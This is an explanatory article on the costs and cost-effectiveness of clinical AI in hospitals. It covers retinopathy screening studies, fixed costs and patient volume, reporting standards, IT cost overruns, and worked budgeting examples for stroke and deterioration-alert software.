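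In Singapore, software working alone saved $11 per patient compared with human graders. If it could not read the photographs of 5% of patients whom a human could have graded, and each of them needed a $100 visit, that would add $5 per patient and cancel nearly half the saving. The combined method would lose less, because a grader could look at the rejected photographs before anyone booked a visit.

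Attendance at follow-up can matter more than any of these costs, since screening prevents blindness only if people who need treatment get it. Among the studies Leigh and colleagues reviewed, one put attendance at 19% in rural China and another at 67% among non-Indigenous Australians. Two Chinese studies assumed that everybody attended, which makes any kind of screening look more effective than it is.

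AI screening may improve follow-up attendance, because patients can get their result before they leave the clinic instead of waiting for a grader. In an American model, Fuller and colleagues assumed that 55% of patients would follow up after AI screening, compared with 11.5% after usual screening. Most other studies assumed no difference, so they may have underestimated the value of AI.

*Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*, a review that pooled earlier studies, attributes the higher attendance after referral to a redesigned service that combines the software with staff who counsel patients and help them book appointments. A study that counts the higher attendance as a benefit should also count the time of those staff.

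### The same software where wages are lower

AI grading saves more where graders are well paid. The prices below cover different parts of the process in different countries, so they are comparable within a row but not between countries.

| Place | With AI | With people | What the price covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | $62 | $77 | Screening and consultations |
| Australia | A$12.20 | A$70.55 | Screening, by an optometrist if without AI |
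| Thailand | $1.00 | $1.70 | Screening |
| Shanghai | $9.60 | $10.10 | Screening, including equipment and staff |
| Rural China | $1.45 | $3.21 | Grading only |

*Artificial Intelligence in Community-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Telemedicine Screening in Urban China* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2023) used costs from Shanghai's screening programme, in which some health centres had already switched to AI. The study simulated 65-year-olds with diabetes for up to 30 years. AI cost $83 less per person in total than human grading, but also reduced health by about 0.005 QALYs per person. Keeping human graders would therefore cost about $15,200 for each QALY gained. Lin and colleagues considered that worth paying, so they judged AI not cost-effective.

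Cheaper grading accounted for at most $15 of the $83, at 50 cents per screening over 30 years of annual screening. The rest presumably came from examining and treating fewer people, because the software had a sensitivity of 80% and missed patients whom human graders would have found under the model's assumptions. A system can appear to save money because it misses disease, so it helps to check where a saving comes from.

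Lin and colleagues assumed that human graders make no mistakes, which biased the comparison against the software. The result also depended heavily on follow-up attendance. If 7.5% more patients went to their appointments after AI screening, AI would become both cheaper and better for patients' health.

*Cost-effectiveness of artificial intelligence screening for diabetic retinopathy in rural China* reached the opposite conclusion. Compared with screening by ophthalmologists, AI saved the health system $35 per person and added 0.04 QALYs. Cheaper grading partly explains the saving. The source of the health gain is less clear, because Leigh and colleagues list a lower sensitivity for the AI (91%) than for the ophthalmologists (96%), and the same attendance at follow-up. Some other assumption in the model must account for the gain.

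Researchers sometimes borrow prices from countries with quite different health systems. A Norwegian study of 33 women found that AI cut the cost of screening from $273 to $131. The $33 it included for the AI was an American reimbursement rate, and a Norwegian hospital might pay much more or less.

### How the number of patients changes the result

Integration and local validation cost roughly the same whether a clinic screens 500 people or 10,000. *Cost-effectiveness of AI for pediatric diabetic eye exams* (Ahmed, Dai and colleagues, 2025) is among the few studies to list such costs. For each American clinic, it includes $10,000 to acquire the system, $3,000 for IT integration, $10,000 for support and $2,800 for space. That is $25,800 in the first year, or $516 per child at a clinic that screens 50 children and $26 at one that screens 1,000. The researchers estimated that AI broke even with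 an eye specialist at 241 children a year.

If a study leaves out a fixed cost, a hospital can add it back:

**cost per QALY = (other extra cost per patient + fixed annual cost ÷ patients per year) ÷ QALYs gained per patient**

In a hypothetical study, AI screening costs £10 more per patient than human grading and adds 0.002 QALYs, about 18 hours of full health. The published result would be £5,000 per QALY, but this would leave out a further £50,000 a year for integration, local validation, training and monitoring.

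| Patients a year | Fixed cost per patient | Total extra cost per patient | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost left out | – | £10 | £5,000 |
| 10,000 | £5 | £15 | £7,500 |
| 2,000 | £25 | £35 | £17,500 |
| 500 | £100 | £110 | £55,000 |

At a threshold of £20,000 per QALY, the system is cost-effective for a clinic with more than about 1,670 patients a year. The omission makes little difference to the largest clinic in the table, but the smallest would pay 11 times the published cost per QALY.

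Molwitz advises hospitals to seek fixed-price contracts instead of paying for each use. A fixed price suits a busy department because its cost per patient falls with every additional scan. The clinic with 500 patients would probably do better to pay per scan or share a system with its neighbours.

Ahmed, Abramoff and Lehmann (2026), in *Five-year cost-effectiveness of AI for adult diabetic eye exams*, found a similar effect of volume in a model of American primary care. They compared AI with an eye specialist and with remote graders, who assess photographs sent from the clinic. If a primary care network was willing to pay $400 per patient over five years, remote grading was the best value at sites that screened up to 2,282 patients, and AI with a handheld camera was the best value at sites that screened more. At $1,500 per patient, AI was the best value above 884 patients.

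But AI wasn't always the best value at high volumes. In a large integrated health system willing to pay $800 per patient, the eye specialist was the best value at every volume from 250 to 14,000 patients, even though AI led to three times as many completed screenings. Screening and treating more people costs more, so the value of AI depends on how much the buyer will pay for better health.

### Good for the health system, bad for the hospital

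Suppose the clinic with 2,000 patients buys the invented system. Its patients gain four QALYs a year, which are worth £80,000 at £20,000 each. The extra cost is £70,000, so the health service has a net benefit of £10,000. But the clinic's own accounts show at least the £50,000 fixed cost and no income to match it, so its finance director could reasonably refuse to buy the system even though an economist would recommend it.

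The savings from preventing blindness are also spread widely. Lin and colleagues estimated that blindness in Shanghai costs $8,920 in the first year. About 40% of that was indirect cost, mainly family members' lost work and services for people with poor sight. An evaluation that counts costs to society as a whole includes these savings, but the health centre that bought the software receives none of them.

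In the United States, the gap depends on what insurers pay for. In a study included in Leigh and colleagues' review, Chen and colleagues compared AI fees with Medicare's payments and concluded that private practices had little financial reason to adopt retinopathy AI. HMP Global Learning Network describes a similar conflict in a model of mammography AI. In that model, insurers could save $412,500 a year if they paid nothing extra for the AI, but centres would then have little incentive to use it.

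Sometimes the hospital gains at the insurer's expense. Molwitz lists software that tracks patients due for follow-up among the clearest economic benefits of radiology AI. This tracking leads to more scans, which insurers pay for. The extra scans may be good medicine, but a study that counts them as a return on investment hasn't shown that care became cheaper.

Anna Barnes, who directs medical physics at the London trust Guy's and St Thomas's, told the conference where Gregory spoke that a hospital's business case depends on which budget pays and which one saves money. She has found that trusts organise care so differently that a single national cost model rarely works at more than one hospital. "You have to know how much you cost now," she said. Without that figure, a trust can't tell whether the AI has saved anything.

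### What CHEERS-AI asks for

CHEERS-AI, published in 2024, is a standard for reporting economic evaluations of AI. It extends CHEERS, a general checklist that many journals require (Sagoo and Richardson, 2024, *Reporting standards for economic evaluations of artificial intelligence interventions*). The general checklist has 28 items, including whose costs a study counts, what it compares AI with, how many years it covers and how it deals with uncertainty. CHEERS-AI adds ten items specific to AI.

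*Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards For Interventions That Use Artificial Intelligence* (Saygin Avsar, Elvidge and colleagues, 2025) describes the development of a reporting standard for economic evaluations of health interventions that use AI. Earlier studies often included little detail about the algorithm or how it was built. The team drew possible items for the standard from two reviews of such studies and invited 119 experts to score them in a three-stage survey.

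None of the 18 retinopathy studies used CHEERS-AI, which most of them predate, and only seven reported following the general checklist. Leigh and colleagues applied the new standard to them and found that most described poorly how the AI would fit into clinical work and IT systems. Few modelled what happens when the software fails or a photograph is unreadable. Gregory, Zanca and colleagues scored 24 studies against CHEERS-AI in *The Health Economic Case for AI in Radiology*, an earlier version of Gregory's radiology review, and only a third got more than 70 points out of 100.

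Better reporting would let a hospital see which costs a study left out, but it would not supply those costs. A study can follow a reporting standard and still leave out integration costs, as long as it reports the omission. El Arab and Al Moosa gave the 19 studies they reviewed 21 to 27 of the 28 points on the general checklist, even though many of those studies omitted set-up and maintenance costs. A hospital that finds such a gap still has to add its own fixed costs and patient numbers to the calculation.

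## Why estimates made in advance go wrong, and how to make better ones

A hospital that wants to add its own costs to a published evaluation has to predict them, and even specialists disagree widely about such predictions. *The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Health Care Spending* (Sahni, Stein and colleagues, 2024) estimated that AI could save the United States $200 billion to $360 billion a year within five years, or 5% to 10% of its health care spending. It put the one-time implementation cost at 1.0 to 1.5 times the annual savings. Sendak and colleagues replied that existing evidence did not support that ratio.

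### A forecast of large savings and a reply

Sahni and colleagues started from what hospitals, doctors' practices and insurers spent in 2019. For each area of work, they estimated the percentage that AI could save after its running costs. Quality and safety software in hospitals, for example, would save $15 billion to $25 billion a year, mostly from the $508 billion that hospitals spend on clinical labour. They based these percentages on their own experience, because few experiments had measured how AI affects costs. The four researchers, three of whom are consultants, acknowledge that their evidence is less rigorous than economists usually expect.

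The forecast describes what could happen if every organisation adopted AI fully. It does not count the value of better health or easier access to care, so the benefit to patients could exceed the savings. It also leaves out generative AI, which Sahni and colleagues expected to increase the potential savings. About a third of the savings would come from administration, where much of the work is repetitive and suits automation.

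At the stated ratio, the one-time cost would be $200 billion to $540 billion, which 12 to 18 months of full savings would pay for. But the ratio excludes new core IT systems and the final work of changing how staff do their jobs, both of which Sahni and colleagues say could be necessary. Nurses did most of that final work for Duke's sepsis system.

Sendak and colleagues think the forecast is too optimistic about the size and timing of the savings. They compare it with a 2005 forecast that connecting health records would save $77.8 billion a year. The government invested about $30 billion, but the effect on hospitals' finances was minimal, and many health systems lost money. They also say the forecast doesn't explain how AI would spread when each site has to connect the software to its own customised records. In their experience, AI use is concentrated in academic medical centres, which handle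 only 35% of US hospital admissions. Where hospitals are paid a fee for each service, the only software that reliably makes them money is software that improves patient flow.

The reply is more convincing about the ratio than about the savings. Health records are a different technology, and one failed forecast doesn't mean the next will fail. But Sahni and colleagues support the ratio only with their own experience. The ratio is also flawed because it ties costs to savings. If the savings turn out half as large, the predicted cost also halves, and the investment still appears to pay for itself within 18 months. A hospital, however, spends the money before it knows what it will save. Under the ratio, Duke's cost of $217,138 for its kidney model would imply net savings of about $145,000 to $217,000 a year, but Duke's savings were still a projection when that cost was published.

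The Peterson Health Technology Institute recently concluded that AI is likely to make American health care more expensive unless government and industry leaders intervene (Owens, 2026, *AI's rocky road in health care*). Kocher, Zhao and Duffy, writing in *NEJM Catalyst*, also expect AI to raise spending in the short to medium term, while improving quality and access. Both attribute much of the expected increase to fee-for-service payment, so their conclusions may not hold in countries that pay hospitals differently.

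### Where the errors come from

A saving is the difference between two costs, so an error in the estimate of what care costs now leads to an error in the forecast saving. Hospitals often lack this baseline. Of the nine studies of decision support systems that Donovan and colleagues reviewed, only two measured staff time with diaries. Four priced the hours planned for training and meetings without allowing for overruns. The English imaging networks also struggled to produce figures from before their launch. Without the missing figures, nobody can tell how large the resulting errors are.

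Estimates also miss work that falls on somebody else's budget. Two of the nine studies costed training for nurses or pharmacists but not for doctors. Six systems required changes to working routines or hospital protocols, but only three studies costed those changes. These omissions may matter less than they seem to. Donovan and colleagues cite research in which counting lost work raised the total by only 4% to 15%. But an AI system whose alerts take up nurses' time every day could add much more.

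Pilots can look cheap because somebody else pays or because enthusiasts do the work. The German government helped fund one hospital's patient data system, and the study of that system left out those investment costs. Other hospitals paid people to promote and support their systems, including a nurse educator for half her working time and a blood transfusion specialist for 80%. Ulfsdotter Gunnarsson and Nilsen (2026), in *Economic evaluation in healthcare implementation*, reviewed 22 studies of how health services introduced new practices, including one at a service that relied on unpaid students. The reviewers warn that ordinary clinics may be unable to copy results that depended on dedicated staff or outside help. A hospital that extends a pilot to more wards should therefore budget for this support as if it had to pay for all of it.

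A system may also be less accurate on local patients than its supplier reported, as Epic's original sepsis model was at Michigan. Any unexpected false alarms then take up staff time that the hospital didn't budget for.

Staff change what they do after launch. At Duke, growing use of the Scout assistant raised the total bill even as each task became cheaper. An Australian hospital in the review by Donovan and colleagues had to buy custom trolleys and laptops with long-lasting batteries after its staff reported problems with the equipment for electronic prescribing.

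A hospital can find a missing baseline or an unpaid helper by asking around before it buys anything. But it has to run a system to learn how accurate it is, and let staff use it to learn how they will respond.

### Optimism and rare, extreme overruns

Planners may also be too optimistic. In the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate the time or money their own project will need even when they know similar projects overran. People picture the steps in their plan and give too little weight to delays they can't picture. A project manager might allow time for integration and training but not for waiting on a safety committee that seldom meets, a delay that held up several English trusts.

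If this were the main problem, most projects would overrun. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) compared estimated and actual costs for 4,677 IT projects from companies and US government agencies. Overruns were roughly as common as underruns, but on average, projects cost 1.8 times their estimates. The most extreme overrun was a small customisation of workflow software, budgeted at $1,500, that cost $425,000.

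About 11% of the projects cost more than twice their estimate. The overruns among them followed a power law, a pattern in which extreme values are much more common than under the familiar bell curve. The curve that Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted to this group implies:

**share of the group costing more than x times the estimate = (2 ÷ x)^1.3**

So 41% of the projects that more than doubled in cost also more than quadrupled, and 12% of them cost over ten times their estimate. On this curve, the projects that more than doubled averaged 8.7 times their estimates, so the other 89% must have averaged almost exactly theirs, and nearly all of the average overrun came from the 11% that more than doubled. The estimates typically included a contingency of no more than 15%, far too little to cover a doubling in cost.

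Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that extreme overruns arise when a problem spreads between connected parts of a system. They ran 5,000 simulations of projects with 300 software components, in which an overrun in one component passed to those connected to it, and found a similar pattern of overruns. They assumed that the full overrun was passed on, so the simulations show only that this explanation is possible. The explanation fits clinical AI fairly well, since a model depends on the patient record, the image store and other systems that different teams control.

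These data don't rule out optimism at an earlier stage, because each estimate came from the final business case, when planners knew more than they did when they first proposed the project. The true overruns may also be worse. Flyvbjerg and colleagues left out running costs and cancelled projects. Only 29 of the 367 firms they approached shared data, and those 29 probably did so because they had less to hide.

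### How far clinical AI resembles other hospital software

The most common projects in that sample were systems for managing supplies, company resources and staff, which differ greatly from clinical software. The nine systems in the review by Donovan and colleagues are more like clinical AI. They included drug ordering, warnings about deteriorating patients and software to reduce unnecessary blood transfusions, and labour was the largest implementation cost for all of them. Hospitals had to train people, run help desks, rewrite protocols and persuade staff to take part. Clinical AI needs the same work, so a hospital can learn a lot about the cost of installing it from its own earlier software projects.

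Older software projects are a poorer guide to costs after installation. A rule that warns doctors about a drug allergy works much the same at any hospital that records allergies properly. A machine learning model can be accurate at one hospital but not at another, and its performance can drift over time, so it needs local validation and monitoring, a cost with no close equivalent in most older software.

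Another hospital's project may be a misleading guide for an estimate. Donovan and colleagues warn that a hospital with less developed IT may need more work to get the same result from the same system. There are also few cases to choose from. Donovan and colleagues rejected 99 articles because the researchers had not costed the implementation. Of the 22 studies that Ulfsdotter Gunnarsson and Nilsen found, 16 reported costs without comparing them with results, and few involved anything like installing software.

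### Early screening and counting minutes

*Estimate the hidden deployment cost of predictive models to improve patient care* (Morse, Bagley and Shah, 2020) proposes three criteria that, applied early, could help hospitals estimate the cost of deploying a model. The paper treats this cost as an underappreciated reason why many algorithms never reach patients. An early screen is useful because the hospital has not yet spent much and can still choose a different project. The hospital could also add questions from its own experience, such as how many local systems the software must connect to and whether anybody has time to act on the results. The answers may show that a project will be expensive, but not whether it will cost £100,000 or £300,000.

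Time-driven costing produces an actual amount. A hospital lists every task, estimates how long each takes and applies two formulas:

**cost of a task = minutes × cost per minute**

**cost per minute = annual cost of the employee or machine ÷ minutes available for work in a year**

The available minutes exclude leave, illness, meetings and breaks. If a nurse costs £54,000 a year and is paid for 1,950 hours, of which 1,500 are available for work, the nurse's time costs 60p a minute. Dividing by the paid hours instead would give 46p and make every task in the budget look 23% cheaper than it is.

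This method reveals hidden labour only in tasks that somebody thought to list. It also can't show whether freeing up staff time will reduce spending.

### Ranges in the FLARE stroke example

Most tasks vary in how long they take, so Idoko, Paudel and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE*, give each task a shortest, a most likely and a longest time, and average the three. In their example, the first step in assessing a stroke patient takes 7, 12 or 60 minutes. The average is 26 minutes, more than twice the most likely time, because a task can run over by much more than it can finish early. A budget that uses only the most likely times will therefore usually be too low, even if each of those times is right.

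The software in this example looks for a blockage in a major artery of the brain on a CT angiogram, a scan of the blood vessels. Doctors still check its result. It would cost about 29,800 Canadian dollars (CAD) to develop and about CAD 188,300 a year to run. The table shows the cost of care per patient and how many patients the service would have to treat to recover the first year's CAD 218,200. The low and high savings, and the patient numbers based on them, come from the published totals.

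| | Low | Expected | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost without AI | CAD 11,491 | CAD 12,099 | CAD 13,011 |
| Cost with AI | CAD 11,466 | CAD 12,045 | CAD 12,914 |
| Saving per patient | CAD 25.10 | CAD 54.65 | CAD 97.50 |
| Patients needed to break even | 8,692 | 3,992 | 2,238 |

Idoko and colleagues give a much narrower range for the break-even point, from 3,871 to 4,114 patients, because they vary the cost of the AI but keep the saving at CAD 54.65. The saving is less certain than the cost. If doctors already read the scans quickly, the software can save little time, and in the pessimistic scenario it never pays for itself.

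Idoko and colleagues assume 5,000 patients a year, which is the number of strokes in the whole province of Alberta. A hospital with 1,000 patients would save CAD 54,650 a year, but running the software would cost more than three times that amount.

Even the expected saving of CAD 54.65 per patient looks too high. The itemised costs include CAD 22.20 per patient for reading the angiogram and CAD 13.80 for confirming a blockage, so software that removed both tasks entirely would save CAD 36. At 5,000 patients a year, that comes to CAD 180,000, which would not quite cover the running costs.

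However, the example's radiologist costs CAD 44.61 an hour, the same as the technologist who operates the scanner, while an emergency doctor costs CAD 130.24. At the emergency doctor's rate, the two specialists who read the angiogram would cost about CAD 65 per patient. The software could then cover its running costs if it removed about 58% of their reading time, so one hourly rate can decide whether the project makes or loses money.

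Idoko and colleagues intended the example to demonstrate the method, not to give exact costs. It demonstrates the method well, since anyone can find the hourly rate and change it. But ranges around listed tasks don't cover overruns as large as those Flyvbjerg and colleagues found. The high estimate for developing the software is 22% above the expected one, while one in nine of the IT projects in their study more than doubled in cost.

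### A five-year budget for an invented hospital

Suppose a hospital with 20,000 stays a year is considering software that warns nurses when a patient may be deteriorating. A nurse checks each flagged patient and calls a doctor if necessary. Staff time costs £1 a minute on average. The software flags 1,000 patients a year (5%) in the low case, 2,000 (10%) in the central case and 4,000 (20%) in the high case. All the figures are assumptions, and the table ignores inflation.

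| Item | Basis | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integration | One-time | £40,000 | £100,000 | £300,000 |
| Local validation | 300, 500 or 1,000 hours | £18,000 | £30,000 | £60,000 |
| Project manager | 6, 12 or 24 months at £5,000 | £30,000 | £60,000 | £120,000 |
| Training, including new staff | 800 people for 30, 60 or 120 minutes | £24,000 | £48,000 | £96,000 |
| Licence | £40,000, £50,000 or £60,000 a year | £200,000 | £250,000 | £300,000 |
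| Monitoring and support | 200, 400 or 800 hours a year | £60,000 | £120,000 | £240,000 |
| Checking flagged patients | 10, 15 or 30 minutes each | £50,000 | £150,000 | £600,000 |
| Extra tests and treatment | £20, £40 or £80 per flagged patient | £100,000 | £400,000 | £1,600,000 |
| Removal | One-time | £10,000 | £20,000 | £50,000 |
| Five-year total | | £532,000 | £1,178,000 | £3,366,000 |

The licence, the figure a supplier is most likely to quote, makes up 21% of the central total. The high total is nearly three times the central one, but it requires every assumption to go wrong together. That is unlikely, but less so than if the assumptions were unrelated. Poor data, for instance, could make integration harder and cause more false alarms.

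The central total isn't the best single forecast either. Averaging the low, central and high values of each assumption, as Idoko and colleagues do with minutes, gives about £1.48 million if the assumptions vary independently. That is 26% more than the central total of £1,178,000, because most of the high values are further from the central values than the low ones are. A finance director who approved the central total would probably need more money later, even if nobody had been optimistic about any one item.

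To see which assumption matters most, the hospital can change one at a time and leave the others at their central values.

| Assumption changed | Total at its low value | Total at its high value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients flagged | £903,000 | £1,728,000 | £825,000 |
| Tests and treatment per flagged patient | £978,000 | £1,578,000 | £600,000 |
| Integration | £1,118,000 | £1,378,000 | £260,000 |
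| Minutes per flagged patient | £1,128,000 | £1,328,000 | £200,000 |
| Monitoring and support | £1,118,000 | £1,298,000 | £180,000 |
| Licence | £1,128,000 | £1,228,000 | £100,000 |

The share of patients flagged affects the total cost most, changing it by more than eight times as much as the licence fee does. The range of 5% to 20% is realistic, since the revised Epic sepsis model flagged 9% or 21% of patients at Mass General Brigham, depending on the threshold. A purchasing team that spends months negotiating the fee but accepts the supplier's figure for alerts is focusing on the less important number. The ranking would differ for software that doesn't produce alerts, and integration might well have the largest effect.

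The budget also shows how much benefit the system must produce to justify its cost. The central total is about £236,000 a year, so at £20,000 per QALY, patients would have to gain about 12 QALYs a year, or the hospital would have to avoid an equivalent amount of spending. In the high case, patients would have to gain 34. The hospital's doctors can judge whether a gain of 12 QALYs is plausible much more easily than they can judge a sensitivity or a return on investment.

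### Finding out before committing

In a silent trial, such as Duke's before the launch of Sepsis Watch, the software runs on live data but staff don't see its results. The hospital can measure the share of patients flagged and the software's accuracy on local patients. But much of the integration has to be done first. In the central case, the hospital would spend about £160,000 on integration, validation and six months of a project manager's time before it had these measurements. Testing the software on old records could give rougher estimates sooner, for not much more than the £30,000 that validation costs.

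Nobody responds to a silent alert, so the trial can't show how long nurses will spend on each patient or how many tests doctors will order. The cost of those tests is the second-largest uncertainty in the budget. The hospital has to launch the system on one or two wards to measure it, preferably with ordinary staffing and without the people who proposed the project. Even then, staff may behave differently once the novelty wears off.

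A staged contract lets the hospital pay for the silent trial first, then for a few wards, and commit to the full licence only if the results meet limits set in advance. If the silent trial found that the software flagged 20% of patients, the hospital could raise the threshold and accept more missed cases, or it could stop. Stopping would cost about £160,000, whereas continuing would bring the expected bill to about £1.7 million.

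Working in stages also has drawbacks. A supplier may charge more for a short commitment, and each decision takes time, which delays a system that might help patients. A contract also can't make managers stop a project they have publicly supported. Managers are more likely to keep to the limits if someone outside the project team checks the results against those limits.

None of these steps protects the hospital from a rare, extreme overrun. To guard against one, it can use reference class forecasting, which bases the budget on how far actual costs exceeded estimates in similar past projects rather than on what could go wrong with the hospital's own plan. If integration costs followed the pattern that Flyvbjerg and colleagues found, raising the budget from £100,000 to £200,000 would be enough in about 89% of cases.

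No affordable reserve would cover the worst cases. An integration that cost ten times its estimate would add £900,000, which is more than the whole cost range for the share of patients flagged. Based on the fitted curve, the chance of an overrun at least that large is a little over 1%, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues found more extreme cases than the curve predicts. A fixed spending limit, at which the hospital stops and reconsiders, would protect it better than a larger reserve.

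The method's estimates are only as reliable as the record they are based on, and no comparable record exists for clinical AI. Hospitals could start one by recording each project's approved estimate and final cost, including for projects they cancelled.
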